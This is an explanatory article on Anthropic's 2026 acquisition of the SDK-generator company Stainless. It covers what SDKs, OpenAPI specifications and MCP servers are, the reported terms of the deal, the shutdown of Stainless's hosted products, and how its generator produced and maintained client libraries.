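# Anthropic's acquisition of the developer-tools company Stainless

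## What an SDK, an API specification and an MCP server are

Stainless was a software company that sold mostly to other software companies. Its customers ran online services that outside programs could use, and Stainless supplied the code that made those services convenient to access, first from ordinary programming languages and later from AI models. On 18 May 2026, Anthropic, the AI safety and research company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models, announced that it was buying Stainless. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed Stainless's products as SDKs (libraries), CLIs (command-line tools) and MCP servers (connectors).

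All of these products are built on an API, or application programming interface. An API is the set of requests one program can send to another and the replies it gets. The OpenAPI Initiative's *Introduction*, a guide from the consortium behind the most widely used format for describing APIs, compares an API with a user interface. A program using an API can make only the requests the API offers, just as someone using a phone app can do only what its buttons and text boxes allow. Each available request is called an endpoint and consists of one address and operation, such as "list all invoices".

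### One question to Claude, sent two ways

Suppose a programmer wants a program in the language Python to ask Claude why the sky is blue. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the program has to send the question over the internet as a web request, the same kind of message that a browser sends to fetch a page. Without the network details, the request looks like this:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer YOUR-SECRET-KEY
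anthropic-version: 2026-10-21
content-type: application/json

{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 2000,
  "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "Why is the sky blue?"}]
}
```

In the first line, `POST` means that the program is sending data, and `/v1/messages` is the endpoint, the address for conversations with Claude. The next three lines are headers, which give information about the request. Anthropic's *API overview* requires a secret key that identifies the account, the dated version of the API that the program expects, and the format of the data that follows. The part in braces is the message, written in a text format called JSON. It names the model, limits the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and contains the question.

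The reply is also JSON. It contains Claude's answer, an identifier, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens in the input and output. In one sample from Anthropic's documentation, a 30-token question received a 309-token answer.

A competent programmer can write all this by hand, along with the extra code for the occasions when something goes wrong. An SDK, or software development kit, saves the trouble. In this context it is a library that lets programmers call an API from one programming language. Through Anthropic's Python SDK, the same question takes one line to set up the connection and one call to send it:

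```
client = Anthropic()
message = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-opus-5-5", max_tokens=2000,
    messages=[{"role": "user", "content": "Why is the sky blue?"}])
```

The library handles authentication by reading the secret key from a setting on the programmer's machine and adding it to every request. It also adds the version and the format, so the programmer no longer has to write the headers.

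The library also defines types, which specify what kind of value belongs in a given place, such as a whole number for `max_tokens` or text for the model's name. According to Anthropic's *Python SDK*, the library includes a type for every request and reply, so a programmer's editor can suggest the available fields and flag a mistake before the program runs. The reply arrives as a Python object, so the program can read `message.content` directly.

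The API reports a failure as a number, such as 401 for a bad key, 429 for too many requests, or 500 and above for a problem on Anthropic's side. The SDK turns each number into a named error that a program can handle separately. If the failure is likely to pass, as with a dropped connection or a 429, the SDK waits briefly and tries again, up to twice by default, before reporting an error. It stops waiting for a reply after ten minutes by default. When the API delivers a long list in pages, the SDK fetches each new page as the program gets to it.

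OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor and the maker of ChatGPT, has a Python library with the same two retries, the same ten-minute limit and almost the same list of named errors. Both companies had used Stainless's generator, which probably explains the similarity.

### What an OpenAPI specification records

An OpenAPI specification is a file that lists an API's endpoints, inputs and outputs in a standard format that software can read. Programmers traditionally got this information from a reference manual, but manuals go out of date, and if a programmer misreads one, the mistake shows up only when the program runs. The OpenAPI format grew out of Swagger, which the company SmartBear donated in 2015, and the OpenAPI Initiative now maintains it under the Linux Foundation. The Initiative reserves "specification" for the format and calls the file a "description", but in everyday use, including Anthropic's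 announcement, "API spec" means the file.

This fragment describes one endpoint of an imaginary billing service:

```
paths:
  /invoices:
    get:
      summary: List all invoices
      parameters:
        - name: limit
          in: query
          schema: { type: integer }
      responses:
        "200":
          description: A list of invoices
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
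                type: array
                items:
                  type: object
                  properties:
                    id: { type: string }
                    total: { type: number }
        "401":
          description: The key is missing or wrong
```

The `get` operation fetches data from the address `/invoices`. A program may send one input, `limit`, which must be a whole number. If the request succeeds (code 200), the reply is a list of invoices, each with a text identifier and a numeric total. A request with a bad key returns the error code 401.

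That is enough for software to write the matching piece of an SDK. In Python, that piece might be a method (a named operation in a library) that programmers use by typing `client.invoices.list(limit=20)`. The address, the rule that `limit` is a whole number and the structure of the reply all come from the file, and the same lines could be used to generate equivalent code in Java or Go. A program that does this is called an SDK generator. Other tools can turn the file into a reference manual, or into a mock server that returns sample replies before the real API exists.

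The file leaves many details open, though. For example, the fragment doesn't specify whether the method is called `invoices.list` or `get_invoices`, or how many retries the library makes. The file may also be incomplete. The OpenAPI Initiative points out that leaving an operation out of a specification doesn't mean the API lacks it. Someone has to settle these matters before a generator can produce a library that programmers will enjoy using.

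### Why SDKs are costly to keep up

For example, if an API has 100 endpoints and the company behind it offers SDKs in 8 languages, it has 800 methods to keep up to date. Each new endpoint requires eight new methods. If the company renames a field that ten endpoints return, it has to correct 80 methods in languages with different conventions, and each correction needs a test and probably a change to the documentation.

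Anthropic maintains SDKs in seven languages and a command-line interface (CLI) named `ant`, which people operate by typing commands. On 30 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a large group of administrative methods left beta testing and moved to a new place in the libraries. The change required new releases of all seven SDKs and `ant`.

Three weeks later, on 21 October, Anthropic released a new version of the API itself, the first since June 2023. Anthropic's *API versions* lists the changes. The API no longer accepts `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k`, three settings that adjusted how random a model's choice of words is. Several fields were also renamed. For instance, the `name` of a user's role became `display_name`. All eight products again needed new releases, and the current list in Anthropic's *SDKs, CLI, and libraries* shows that many more had followed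 by the end of November.

| Product | 30 September 2026 | 21 October 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.10.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.6.0 |
| TypeScript | 0.130.0 | 1.0.0 | 1.6.0 |
| C# | 12.52.0 | 13.0.0 | 13.6.0 |
| Go | 1.77.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.7.0 |
| Java | 2.67.0 | 3.0.0 | 3.6.0 |
| PHP | 0.53.0 | 1.0.0 | 1.6.0 |
| Ruby | 1.75.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.6.0 |
| `ant` (CLI) | 1.37.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.7.1 |

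A rise in the first number warns programmers that the new release may break code that worked with the old one. Programs already in use had some protection in October, since each major version of an SDK uses one version of the API by default, and Anthropic preserves the existing inputs and outputs of any given API version. But the new libraries still had to be produced. A company that writes its SDKs by hand needs people fluent in every language each time this happens, or it lets some languages fall behind. Anthropic instead used Stainless's software, which had generated all its official SDKs since the early days of the API.

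### Agents, tool calls and MCP

In the examples so far, a person decided which request to send and wrote a program to send it. AI models now make many of these decisions. Anthropic cited this shift "from models that answer to agents that act" as the background to the purchase.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. For example, developers give coding tasks to Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic.

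An example in the documentation of Anthropic's Python SDK shows how a tool call works. A program sends Claude a question about the weather in San Francisco and a description of a tool, `get_weather`, that takes a location. Claude has no weather data, so it replies with a tool call, a structured request that names `get_weather` and fills in the location. The program runs the tool, which returns 68°F and sunny, and sends this result to Claude in a second request. Claude can then answer the question or call another tool. Claude only requests the call and the program runs it, so a programmer can make the program refuse.

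The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Before then, connecting a model to a calendar, a company database and a chat service took separate custom code for each. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented this as the obstacle to connecting AI systems on a large scale. The protocol's documentation likens it to a USB-C port. If 10 AI applications each need their own connector to 50 services, developers must write 500 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, 60 pieces of software are enough, one for each application and each service.

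An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It can run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. The protocol's documentation gives the examples of a server for reading files, which runs on the user's computer, and the server for Sentry, a service that tracks software faults, which runs on Sentry's platform.

Two messages do most of the work, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out both. The AI application first sends `tools/list`, and the server replies with the name of each tool, a description of what it does and the inputs it takes. The application shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends `tools/call`. For the imaginary billing service, the core of that message might be:

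```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_invoices", "arguments": {"limit": 20}}}
```

The server would then make the ordinary web request to `/invoices` and pass back the result. If a call fails for a reason the model could fix, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation in words so that the model can correct itself and retry. The standard also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Servers can also offer data and ready-made prompts, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) puts only tools under the model's control and leaves the use of data and prompts to the application and the user.

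MCP has spread beyond Anthropic. ChatGPT supports it, as do the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and over 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP SDKs, which are libraries for building MCP software. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads. Build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these totals are a better guide to activity than to the number of people involved.

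An SDK and an MCP server can reach the same endpoint, but they differ in who chooses the operation and when. A programmer uses the documentation to choose `client.invoices.list` while writing the program, and can test that choice before anyone depends on it, whereas a model chooses in the middle of a task, based on the names and descriptions the server supplies. A programmer can clear up a vague description with a few minutes in the manual, but a model may choose the wrong tool. Every description also adds to the text the model must process, so a tidy SDK with 100 methods does not automatically translate into a usable MCP server with 100 tools. Both can still start from the same OpenAPI specification, which is how Stainless came to sell both.

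## The terms of the purchase and the closing of Stainless's products

### The company before the sale

Alex Rattray founded Stainless in early 2022. He had previously worked at Stripe, an online payments company, where he led work on API documentation and on tools for making SDKs. *Investing in Stainless* (Li and Li, 2024) says he also designed the system that generated Stripe's own libraries. Jennifer Li and Yoko Li were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had just invested in Stainless, so their account is friendly.

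Rattray explained why he started the company in a December 2024 blog post, *Towards the API platform we always wanted*. He wrote that most companies couldn't afford to do what Stripe did, and that code from existing generators often read like a machine translation. Stainless would produce libraries that felt handwritten and keep them current, so customers wouldn't need full-time engineers for the job. The customers he cited included Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. An engineer there said that within a few months Cloudflare had gone from inconsistent, hand-maintained SDKs to automatic releases covering more than 1,000 endpoints in three languages.

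By then the customers also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the video-generation company Runway and several financial technology firms. The same post announced a $25 million Series A, usually a young company's first large round of venture funding, led by Andreessen Horowitz. Sequoia and The General Partnership invested again, and the new investors included Felicis, Zapier, MongoDB Ventures and Claire Hughes Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Stripe. Digital Watch's *AI-powered platform automates SDK creation from APIs* puts the total raised at $35 million, which implies about $10 million in earlier funding.

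Stainless had little revenue for a company with those customers. SiliconANGLE's *Stainless Software gets $25M in funding to bring AI-generated SDKs to developers* (2024) reported that Stainless had about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, from what Rattray described as hundreds of paying customers. A single SDK was free, and paid plans ran from $250 a month to $30,000 a year. At the lowest paid price, about 330 customers would bring in $1 million a year.

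Stainless had about 20 employees at the time, according to Digital Watch. A later, undated company profile on the jobs site Zero G Talent, *Stainless*, lists at least 83, but it gives the wrong founding year, so the figure is rough at best.

In 2024, Rattray predicted that AI agents would depend on well-designed APIs and favour them. The investors Li and Li argued that a badly made SDK does more damage when the user is an AI system making thousands of requests, because one failed call can break a chain of automated steps. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the purchase 17 months later.

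### The announcements of 18 May 2026

Anthropic and Stainless published announcements on the same day. Anthropic argued that an agent is only as capable as the systems it can reach. For example, an agent that drafts a perfect invoice still can't send it without a working connection to the billing service. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, said the company wanted the Stainless team to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools.

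In *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, Rattray (2026) wrote that developers in 2022 typed their code themselves, perhaps with some help from autocomplete, and that by 2026 AI had transformed how people wrote software and used APIs. He called Anthropic one of Stainless's oldest and closest partners and said the two had worked together on nearly every launch of the Claude API. He also cited Anthropic's lead in connecting agents to complex APIs and its reach among developers and large companies. The Stainless team would join the group that builds the Claude Platform, which consists of Anthropic's API and the developer services around it.

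Anthropic was already getting Stainless's work as a customer, but ownership gave it the team's full attention. Until May, Stainless's engineers had divided their time among hundreds of companies, including Anthropic's direct competitors. Rattray attributed the closure of the hosted products to the team's new focus on the Claude Platform and on connecting agents to APIs.

Only Rattray's announcement mentions the closure. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of companies relied on Stainless but did not mention that the service was ending. It did confirm the wind-down to the press, as Abdullahi (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google*.

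Rattray also said that, by the company's estimate, roughly a quarter of the world's professional software developers had used an SDK or visited a documentation site that a customer had made with Stainless. He didn't explain how the company arrived at this figure. The definition is generous, since it includes anyone who visited a single documentation page at any point in the company's history. A very large number is plausible because OpenAI was a customer, but far fewer developers would have depended on Stainless's output in May 2026.

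At least one Stainless engineer did not move to Anthropic. Brandur Leach, who had joined Stainless about six months earlier, wrote in his newsletter *That was fast* (2026) that he had not known the sale was coming. The company cancelled the unreleased product he had been working on, which he thought had serious promise. Leach still called the sale a favourable outcome for someone who had been there so briefly, but he apologised to readers for having promoted a company that was absorbed into another a few months later. Neither announcement gives the number of staff Anthropic took on.

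Abdullahi counts Stainless as Anthropic's fourth acquisition in roughly six months, after Bun, whose software runs JavaScript programs, and the startups Vercept and Coefficient Bio. The news that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, was joining Anthropic came separately on 19 May, and neither of the previous day's announcements mentions him.

### The price

Neither company disclosed what Anthropic paid, or whether it paid in cash or shares. Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic, also gave no terms in its notice about the deal.

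Before the announcement, Stephanie Palazzolo and Katie Roof reported in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Buy Developer Tools Startup Used by OpenAI, Google* that Anthropic was in advanced talks to buy Stainless for "at least $300 million", citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal. Abdullahi wrote after the announcement that the deal could be worth more than $300 million, but this was based on earlier reporting cited by the news site TechCrunch and adds no new evidence. The final price may have been different, since the talks were still going on when the source described them.

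If the figure is about right, Anthropic paid more than eight times what investors had put into Stainless, and about 300 times its annual recurring revenue at the end of 2024. Revenue had probably grown a good deal by May 2026, but even if it had grown tenfold, the price would have been about 30 times revenue. Anthropic must have been buying the team and the technology, because it gave up the subscription income when it closed the hosted products.

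Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) could have given a more reliable figure, but its opening pages give no price for Stainless. A company planning to sell shares to the public in the United States files this form to describe its business and finances to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, two weeks after the purchase, and filed publicly on 26 October. The National Law Review's analysis of that filing and of the 2 November amendment also gives no price. It concentrates on information that Anthropic first left blank and later added, chiefly its third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations.

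Companies normally report the cost of an acquisition in the notes to their accounts if it is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. The Stainless purchase may not be. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the National Law Review, so $300 million would be less than 2% of that. Anthropic could reasonably report a purchase of that size together with its other acquisitions, or leave it out.

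### What closed and what customers kept

The first restrictions took effect immediately, on 18 May. "Starting today, new signups, projects, and SDKs will not be available," Rattray wrote. This also limited existing customers. If the imaginary billing service from the previous section already had Stainless SDKs in Python and Go, it could no longer add one in Java or start a project for a second API.

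The rest of the wind-down covered every hosted product, meaning software that runs on the vendor's servers and stops working when the vendor shuts it down. These products included Stainless's SDK generator and its Docs Platform, which produced documentation sites. Customers owned the SDKs they had already generated, with full rights to modify and extend them, but the generator itself went to Anthropic.

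Two competitors, APIMatic and Scalar, explained the practical details to Stainless's customers. APIMatic has sold an SDK generator since the mid-2010s and offered paying Stainless customers half off their first year. Scalar, which also sells a generator, published *The Stainless SDK generator wind-down* (2026). Both companies stood to gain from customers' anxiety, though Scalar discloses its interest at the top of the page and recommends rival products for some needs. The table combines their accounts with Rattray's terms.

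| Part of the service | From 18 May 2026 | Once the hosted products stop |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts, projects and languages | Closed | Closed |
| SDKs already published | Keep working | Keep working |
| Regeneration after an API change | Existing projects only | Ends |
| Automatic publishing of new releases | Existing projects only | Ends |
| Documentation sites | Existing sites only | Customers must run their own copies |
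| Support from Stainless | Existing customers only | Ends |

The published SDKs keep working because they don't need Stainless's servers. Programmers download them from public sites such as PyPI, the main source of Python packages. When a program calls `client.invoices.list`, the request goes directly to the billing service.

Without Stainless's generator, a customer has to find another way to update its libraries when its API changes. If the billing service began to return a `currency` with each invoice, someone at the billing company would have to add the new field to each library by hand or set up another generator. Scalar therefore argued that a customer's deadline was its own next API change, whatever date Stainless chose. A company whose API rarely changes might have months, while one that adds endpoints every week would fall behind almost at once.

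Customers already held the files for their SDKs, but the documentation sites were more urgent because Stainless kept their source files in its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Scalar advised Docs Platform users to copy the site files immediately, even if they hadn't decided where to move the site. Users would then have to take over the hosting, the web address and the automated steps that publish each update.

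Stainless gave customers a transition page that required an account. According to APIMatic, Stainless's transition guide suggested three ways to manage without a paid service: maintaining the SDKs by hand, giving the work to a coding agent such as Claude Code, or switching to an open-source generator. APIMatic estimated that maintaining them by hand would take the full-time work of 0.5 to 1.5 senior engineers, even for a small API with one or two languages. APIMatic sells an alternative to doing this work by hand, and its estimate looks high for an API that seldom changes.

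Abdullahi described the closure as a way of cutting off the competition, since rival AI companies now had to maintain their libraries themselves or find a replacement. The terms partly fit that description, because Anthropic kept a generator that its competitors lost. But the same terms applied to a payments startup and to OpenAI, and they left every customer with working code. The harm to Anthropic's rivals depends on how easily they could replace the generator, and OpenAI and Google each found a way to carry on.

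### The end date

Rattray announced on 18 May that Stainless was no longer taking new work, but he set no end date for existing projects. The two competitors disagree about that date. APIMatic told customers that the hosted platform would wind down on 1 September 2026 and urged them to begin moving four to six weeks before then. Scalar checked Stainless's announcement on 16 August and 26 September and found no end date for existing projects either time. It added that Stainless hadn't said whether those projects' builds would stop at all.

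Both accounts could be right. Scalar relied on what Stainless had made public, and acknowledged that it couldn't see the transition page. APIMatic referred to Stainless's transition guide and summarised its advice, so it had probably seen the guide or heard about it from a customer. The simplest explanation is that Stainless gave the date to its customers and never added it to the public announcement.

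That makes 1 September the best available date for the planned end of the service. The only source for it is APIMatic, a competitor that a deadline helped to sell migrations. APIMatic also wrote its page before that date, so the page can't show that the generator actually stopped then. Scalar's September page doesn't settle the question because it is inconsistent. It lists regeneration among the things that stop, but it also advises customers to record the names of their SDKs' methods "while you can still regenerate" them. That advice may be left over from August, or some projects may still have been building in late September.

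## How Stainless turned an API specification into SDKs

Stainless's generator took an OpenAPI specification and a settings file named `stainless.yml` from each customer. It used them to write a complete library in every language the customer had chosen, and the customer then reviewed and released the result. The generator ran again whenever the customer changed either file or Stainless improved the generator.

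The imaginary billing service from the earlier sections is small enough to follow through the whole process. Suppose its API has two endpoints, one that lists invoices and one that creates them. Leaving out authentication and error codes, its OpenAPI file might contain this:

```
paths:
  /invoices:
    get:
      summary: List all invoices
      parameters:
        - { name: cursor, in: query, schema: { type: string } }
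        - { name: limit, in: query, schema: { type: integer } }
      responses:
        "200":
          description: One page of invoices
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: object
                properties:
                  data:
                    type: array
                    items: { $ref: "#/components/schemas/Invoice" }
                  next_cursor: { type: string, nullable: true }
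    post:
      summary: Create an invoice
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema: { $ref: "#/components/schemas/Invoice" }
      responses:
        "200":
          description: The new invoice
          content:
            application/json:
              schema: { $ref: "#/components/schemas/Invoice" }
components:
  schemas:
    Invoice:
      type: object
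      properties:
        id: { type: string, readOnly: true }
        customer: { type: string }
        total: { type: number }
```

Each `$ref` points to the invoice definition at the bottom, so both endpoints share it. This version of the API returns long lists in pages. Each reply includes a `next_cursor`, which the program sends back to get the next page.

### Correcting the OpenAPI file

Many OpenAPI files contain small mistakes that a human reader would hardly notice. *Stainless Transforms*, by El-Borai and Kim, lists the faults Stainless had seen across thousands of files. For example, a file may declare an ID as a whole number when the API returns text, or give a field a name like `class`, which has a special meaning in many programming languages. A generator copies such mistakes into every library. A Java program that expects a number would then fail when it received an ID such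 as `inv_42`.

Stainless advised customers to correct the file itself if it misdescribed the API. Sometimes this wasn't practical, for instance when other software produced the file automatically. El-Borai (2026), in *Transforms*, announced another option in January 2026. A transform is an instruction that changes how the generator sees the specification and leaves the original file alone. If the billing service's file wrongly declared invoice totals as text, this transform would correct it:

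```
openapi:
  transforms:
    - command: update
      reason: "Totals are numbers, not text"
      args:
        target: "$.components.schemas.Invoice.properties.total.type"
        value: "number"
```

The `target` line gives the location of the mistake. Another command, `append`, adds a missing field. Stainless designed it to fail if the field already exists, so teams find out when they can delete a temporary fix.

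This cleaning could be the slowest part of the work. In a 2024 Hacker News discussion of the product's launch, one customer reported that their first SDK had taken many months instead of one or two because their company had to tidy up its specification. The customer didn't blame Stainless, since the specification needed the work anyway.

### The settings in stainless.yml

Stainless produced a first draft of `stainless.yml` from the specification, and the customer then edited it. The billing service's file might look like this:

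```
organization:
  name: billing
resources:
  invoices:
    models:
      invoice: "#/components/schemas/Invoice"
    methods:
      list: get /invoices
      create: post /invoices
pagination:
  - type: cursor
    name: invoice_pages
    request:
      limit: { type: integer }
      cursor: { type: string }
    response:
      next_cursor: { type: string, nullable: true }
      data: { type: array, items: {} }
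client_settings:
  idempotency:
    header: Idempotency-Key
  opts:
    api_key:
      type: string
      auth: { security_scheme: BearerAuth }
      read_env: BILLING_API_KEY
targets:
  python:
    package_name: billing
    production_repo: billing-co/billing-python
    publish:
      pypi: true
```

A resource is a group of related methods. Under `invoices`, the line `list: get /invoices` attaches the name `list` to an endpoint. The `models` entry gives invoices a single type throughout the library. Without it, according to Stainless's *Configure your SDKs*, the generator would create a separate type for each method's reply, even if the replies contained the same kind of object. Programmers would then have an `InvoiceListResponse` and an `InvoiceCreateResponse` instead of a single `Invoice`.

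The `pagination` entry identifies the fields that a program uses to move through a long list. Stainless supported several common patterns, such as cursors and page numbers, but APIs that used other patterns got no automatic paging. The company uses `client_settings` to choose where the library looks for the secret key. The `targets` entry lists the languages, the name of each package and where to publish it.

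Stainless kept all this in a separate file because it concerns the libraries and doesn't belong in a description of the API. With both files in place, a Python programmer could write:

```
from billing import Billing

client = Billing()
client.invoices.create(customer="Ada Ltd", total=120)

for invoice in client.invoices.list(limit=20):
    print(invoice.id, invoice.total)
```

### Writing the code for each language

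Rattray explained in the Hacker News discussion that Stainless designed a separate generator for each language around that language's conventions. The company even made separate libraries for Java and Kotlin, although Kotlin programs can use Java code. The same `create` entry therefore led to slightly different calls:

```
Python       client.invoices.create(customer="Ada Ltd", total=120)
TypeScript   client.invoices.create({ customer: "Ada Ltd", total: 120 })
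Go           client.Invoices.New(ctx, billing.InvoiceNewParams{ ... })
```

Go programmers usually name a function that creates something `New`, so the generator translated `create` to `New` and `retrieve` to `Get`.

Opinions differed on how natural the generated SDKs felt. Several customers in the discussion praised them, but one critic called the Go code horrible and quoted a call from Cloudflare's library that wrapped every value in a helper function, `cloudflare.F(...)`.

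### Adding an endpoint and keeping hand edits

Now suppose that the billing service adds a third endpoint, which emails an invoice to the customer. The company describes it in the OpenAPI file:

```
  /invoices/{invoice_id}/send:
    post:
      summary: Send an invoice
      parameters:
        - name: invoice_id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
      responses:
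        "200":
          description: The invoice is on its way
```

It also adds one line to the methods in `stainless.yml`:

```
      send: post /invoices/{invoice_id}/send
```

If the company had added only this second line, the generator would have skipped the endpoint and reported an error. With both changes, it regenerates the library, and Python programmers can call `client.invoices.send("inv_42")`. Every other language in `targets` gets its own version of `send` at the same time.

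A company might edit its library by hand to improve a comment or add a helper method, and a generator that rewrote every file would erase that work when it regenerated the library. Stainless used a three-way merge to preserve these edits, as it explained in *Add custom code*. The merge compares three versions of a file. Speakeasy, a rival that uses the same method, calls them base (the generator's previous output), current (the customer's edited copy) and new (the generator's latest output) in its *Custom code technical reference*. If only one of the current and new versions has changed something from the base, the merge keeps that change.

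| Part of the file | Base | Current | New | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on `create` | Create an invoice | Create an invoice in euros | Create an invoice | Create an invoice in euros |
| `send` method | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |

Edits can conflict when both sides have changed the same thing. If the company had also changed the summary in its OpenAPI file to "Create a draft invoice", the new comment would conflict with the hand-edited one. Stainless first tried an ordinary merge, which compares lines of text, using Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around. If that failed, it tried a semantic merge, which works on the structure of the code and can recognise, for example, that two methods added at the same spot are separate and keep both. *Semantic custom code conflict resolution* (Morphis, 2025) announced the semantic merge in February 2025 as a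 way to settle repetitive, low-risk conflicts.

It couldn't settle every conflict. If two versions of a comment differed, for example, someone had to choose between them. Stainless then opened a pull request, a proposed change that people review on GitHub, with the conflict highlighted. Stainless had to apply generated changes in order, so until the customer resolved the conflict, it held back all later ones to that library, including any new endpoints.

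Customers also could not exempt a generated file from regeneration. Stainless recommended putting helper functions in new files, which the generator never touched.

### Review and publication

After merging the changes, Stainless gathered them in a release pull request. By default, nothing was released until the customer approved that pull request, so the customer could release `send` the same day or wait and release it with other changes.

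Stainless also proposed the version number. According to Stainless's *Publish your SDKs*, a new feature raised the middle number and a fix raised the last one. If the previous version of the billing library was 1.4.2, adding `send` would make it 1.5.0. Removing a method, which could break users' code, would make it 2.0.0.

After approval, the new version went to the public registry for its language, such as PyPI for Python. The published code was in a GitHub repository owned by the customer, and libraries not yet published were in one owned by Stainless.

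### What the generated code does at run time

Most of the code in a published library deals with matters that the billing service's two files barely mention.

The library's types let a code editor catch a mistake such as `total="a lot"`, but Stainless deliberately left out a check at run time. One advantage is that an old copy of the library won't reject a value the API has recently begun to accept.

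A programmer can use an ordinary loop to go through results as one list, while the library fetches each page as needed. If the billing service holds 45 invoices, `client.invoices.list(limit=20)` first fetches 20. When the loop reaches the end of that page, the library requests the next 20, and then the last 5.

Streaming lets a program use a reply before it is complete. A chatbot, for instance, can show each part of an answer as the model writes it. The server sends the parts over one open connection, and the library turns them into objects the program can loop over. Rattray said in 2024 that streaming was a premium feature. It mattered most to AI companies, which were among Stainless's best-known customers.

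Retries have the most detailed rules. The defaults in Stainless's *Configure SDK client settings* are:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Retries after a failed request | 2 |
| Wait before the first retry | 0.5 seconds |
| Longest wait between retries | 8 seconds |
| Random variation in the wait | 25% |
| Time limit for each attempt | 60 seconds |

The library retries after lost connections, errors 408, 409 and 429, and any error numbered 500 or above. The wait grows with each attempt and varies randomly, so that thousands of programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry together. The API's response can also set the length of the wait or prevent a retry.

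According to its documentation, Cloudflare's TypeScript library has the same two retries and one-minute limit, and it retries requests that time out. A call to a server that never responds can therefore take about three minutes to fail, because the library makes three 60-second attempts with short waits between them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's libraries evidently keep the Stainless default of two retries. Their ten-minute time limit is longer than the default, presumably because each company raised it to allow for slow responses from large models.

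Retrying a request that changes data can do harm. If the connection drops after the server has saved a new invoice but before the reply arrives, the library would try again, and the recipient would get two invoices. The `idempotency` entry in `stainless.yml` makes the library attach a random key to each request that might change data, so that the server can recognise the second attempt as a repeat. This works only if the API checks the key, and Stainless's customer has to build that check.

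Each request also carries headers that give the library's language and version, the operating system and the number of retries so far. The customer's API receives these headers, so the customer can check how many programs still use an old version before dropping support for it.

### Why the specification can't reproduce an SDK

The public surface of an SDK consists of the names and signatures that users' code relies on. Much of it is missing from the OpenAPI file. Suppose the billing service loses its `stainless.yml` and gives the same OpenAPI file to another generator. That generator has to invent a name for the third endpoint, and it reasonably picks `send_invoice`:

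```
client.invoices.send("inv_42")           # the old library
client.invoices.send_invoice("inv_42")   # the new library
```

Both calls send the same web request, and neither the API nor its specification has changed. But installing the new library breaks every program that uses `send`. A Python program fails only when it reaches that call, possibly weeks later, and customers stop getting their invoices. Java and Go programmers find out sooner, because their programs won't compile.

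The OpenAPI format has an optional field for naming an operation, `operationId`, but an SDK doesn't have to use that name. In Stainless's own sample files, the specification names one operation `getStatus`, while `stainless.yml` turns it into `client.status()`. How methods are grouped is also a choice. Stainless's guide gives the example of an endpoint that lists an account's friends, which could become either `client.accounts.friends.list` or `client.accounts.list_friends`. Customers could write their chosen names into the OpenAPI file with Stainless's `x-stainless-method` field, but other generators don't have to support it.

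Even `stainless.yml` is incomplete, because it contains the word `create` but the rule that turns `create` into `New` in Go is in the generator. Stainless also changed such rules over time. *SDK and config editions* explains that, to avoid surprising customers, Stainless released incompatible changes as dated "editions", which each customer could adopt when ready. Reproducing a library exactly therefore requires the specification, the settings, the right edition of the generator and any hand edits.

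Stripe had faced this problem years earlier, when it replaced its handwritten libraries with generated ones. The new code had to accept every call the old code accepted, or it would have broken users' programs. The work took a long time, brandur recalled.

Stainless offered some help with deliberate changes. If the billing service built a better endpoint for creating invoices, it could make `create` an alias for the new one, and users' code would keep the familiar name. But the new endpoint may expect different inputs. In *Migrate an endpoint to a new version*, Stainless told customers to treat the switch as a major release and supply instructions. It also sold a service called *Breaking change detection*, which detected accidental breaking changes, but only to enterprise customers.

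### Languages and other outputs

By early 2026, Stainless generated libraries in eight programming languages. It also produced MCP servers and three other kinds of software from the same two files.

| Output | Status | Main place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Available | npm |
| Python | Available | PyPI |
| Go | Available | GitHub |
| Java | Available | Maven Central |
| Kotlin | Available | Maven Central |
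| Ruby | Available | RubyGems |
| PHP | Generally available from January 2026 | Packagist |
| C# | Generally available from January 2026 | NuGet |
| Terraform provider | Generally available from May 2025 | Terraform Registry |
| Command-line tool | Experimental from September 2025, full launch in January 2026 | GitHub and Homebrew |
| SQL extension | Experimental | PGXN |

The command-line tool wraps the Go library, so the billing service's users could type `billing invoices list` in a terminal. Hill (2025) introduced it as an experiment in *CLI generator*. By the full launch, Kim's *Stainless CLI generator* was also promoting it as an interface for agents. In Stainless's own test with the music service Spotify, Claude Code used the tool's built-in help to find the commands and then made valid requests. Deeply nested inputs make commands clumsy, and beyond two levels users have to supply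 a block of JSON or YAML.

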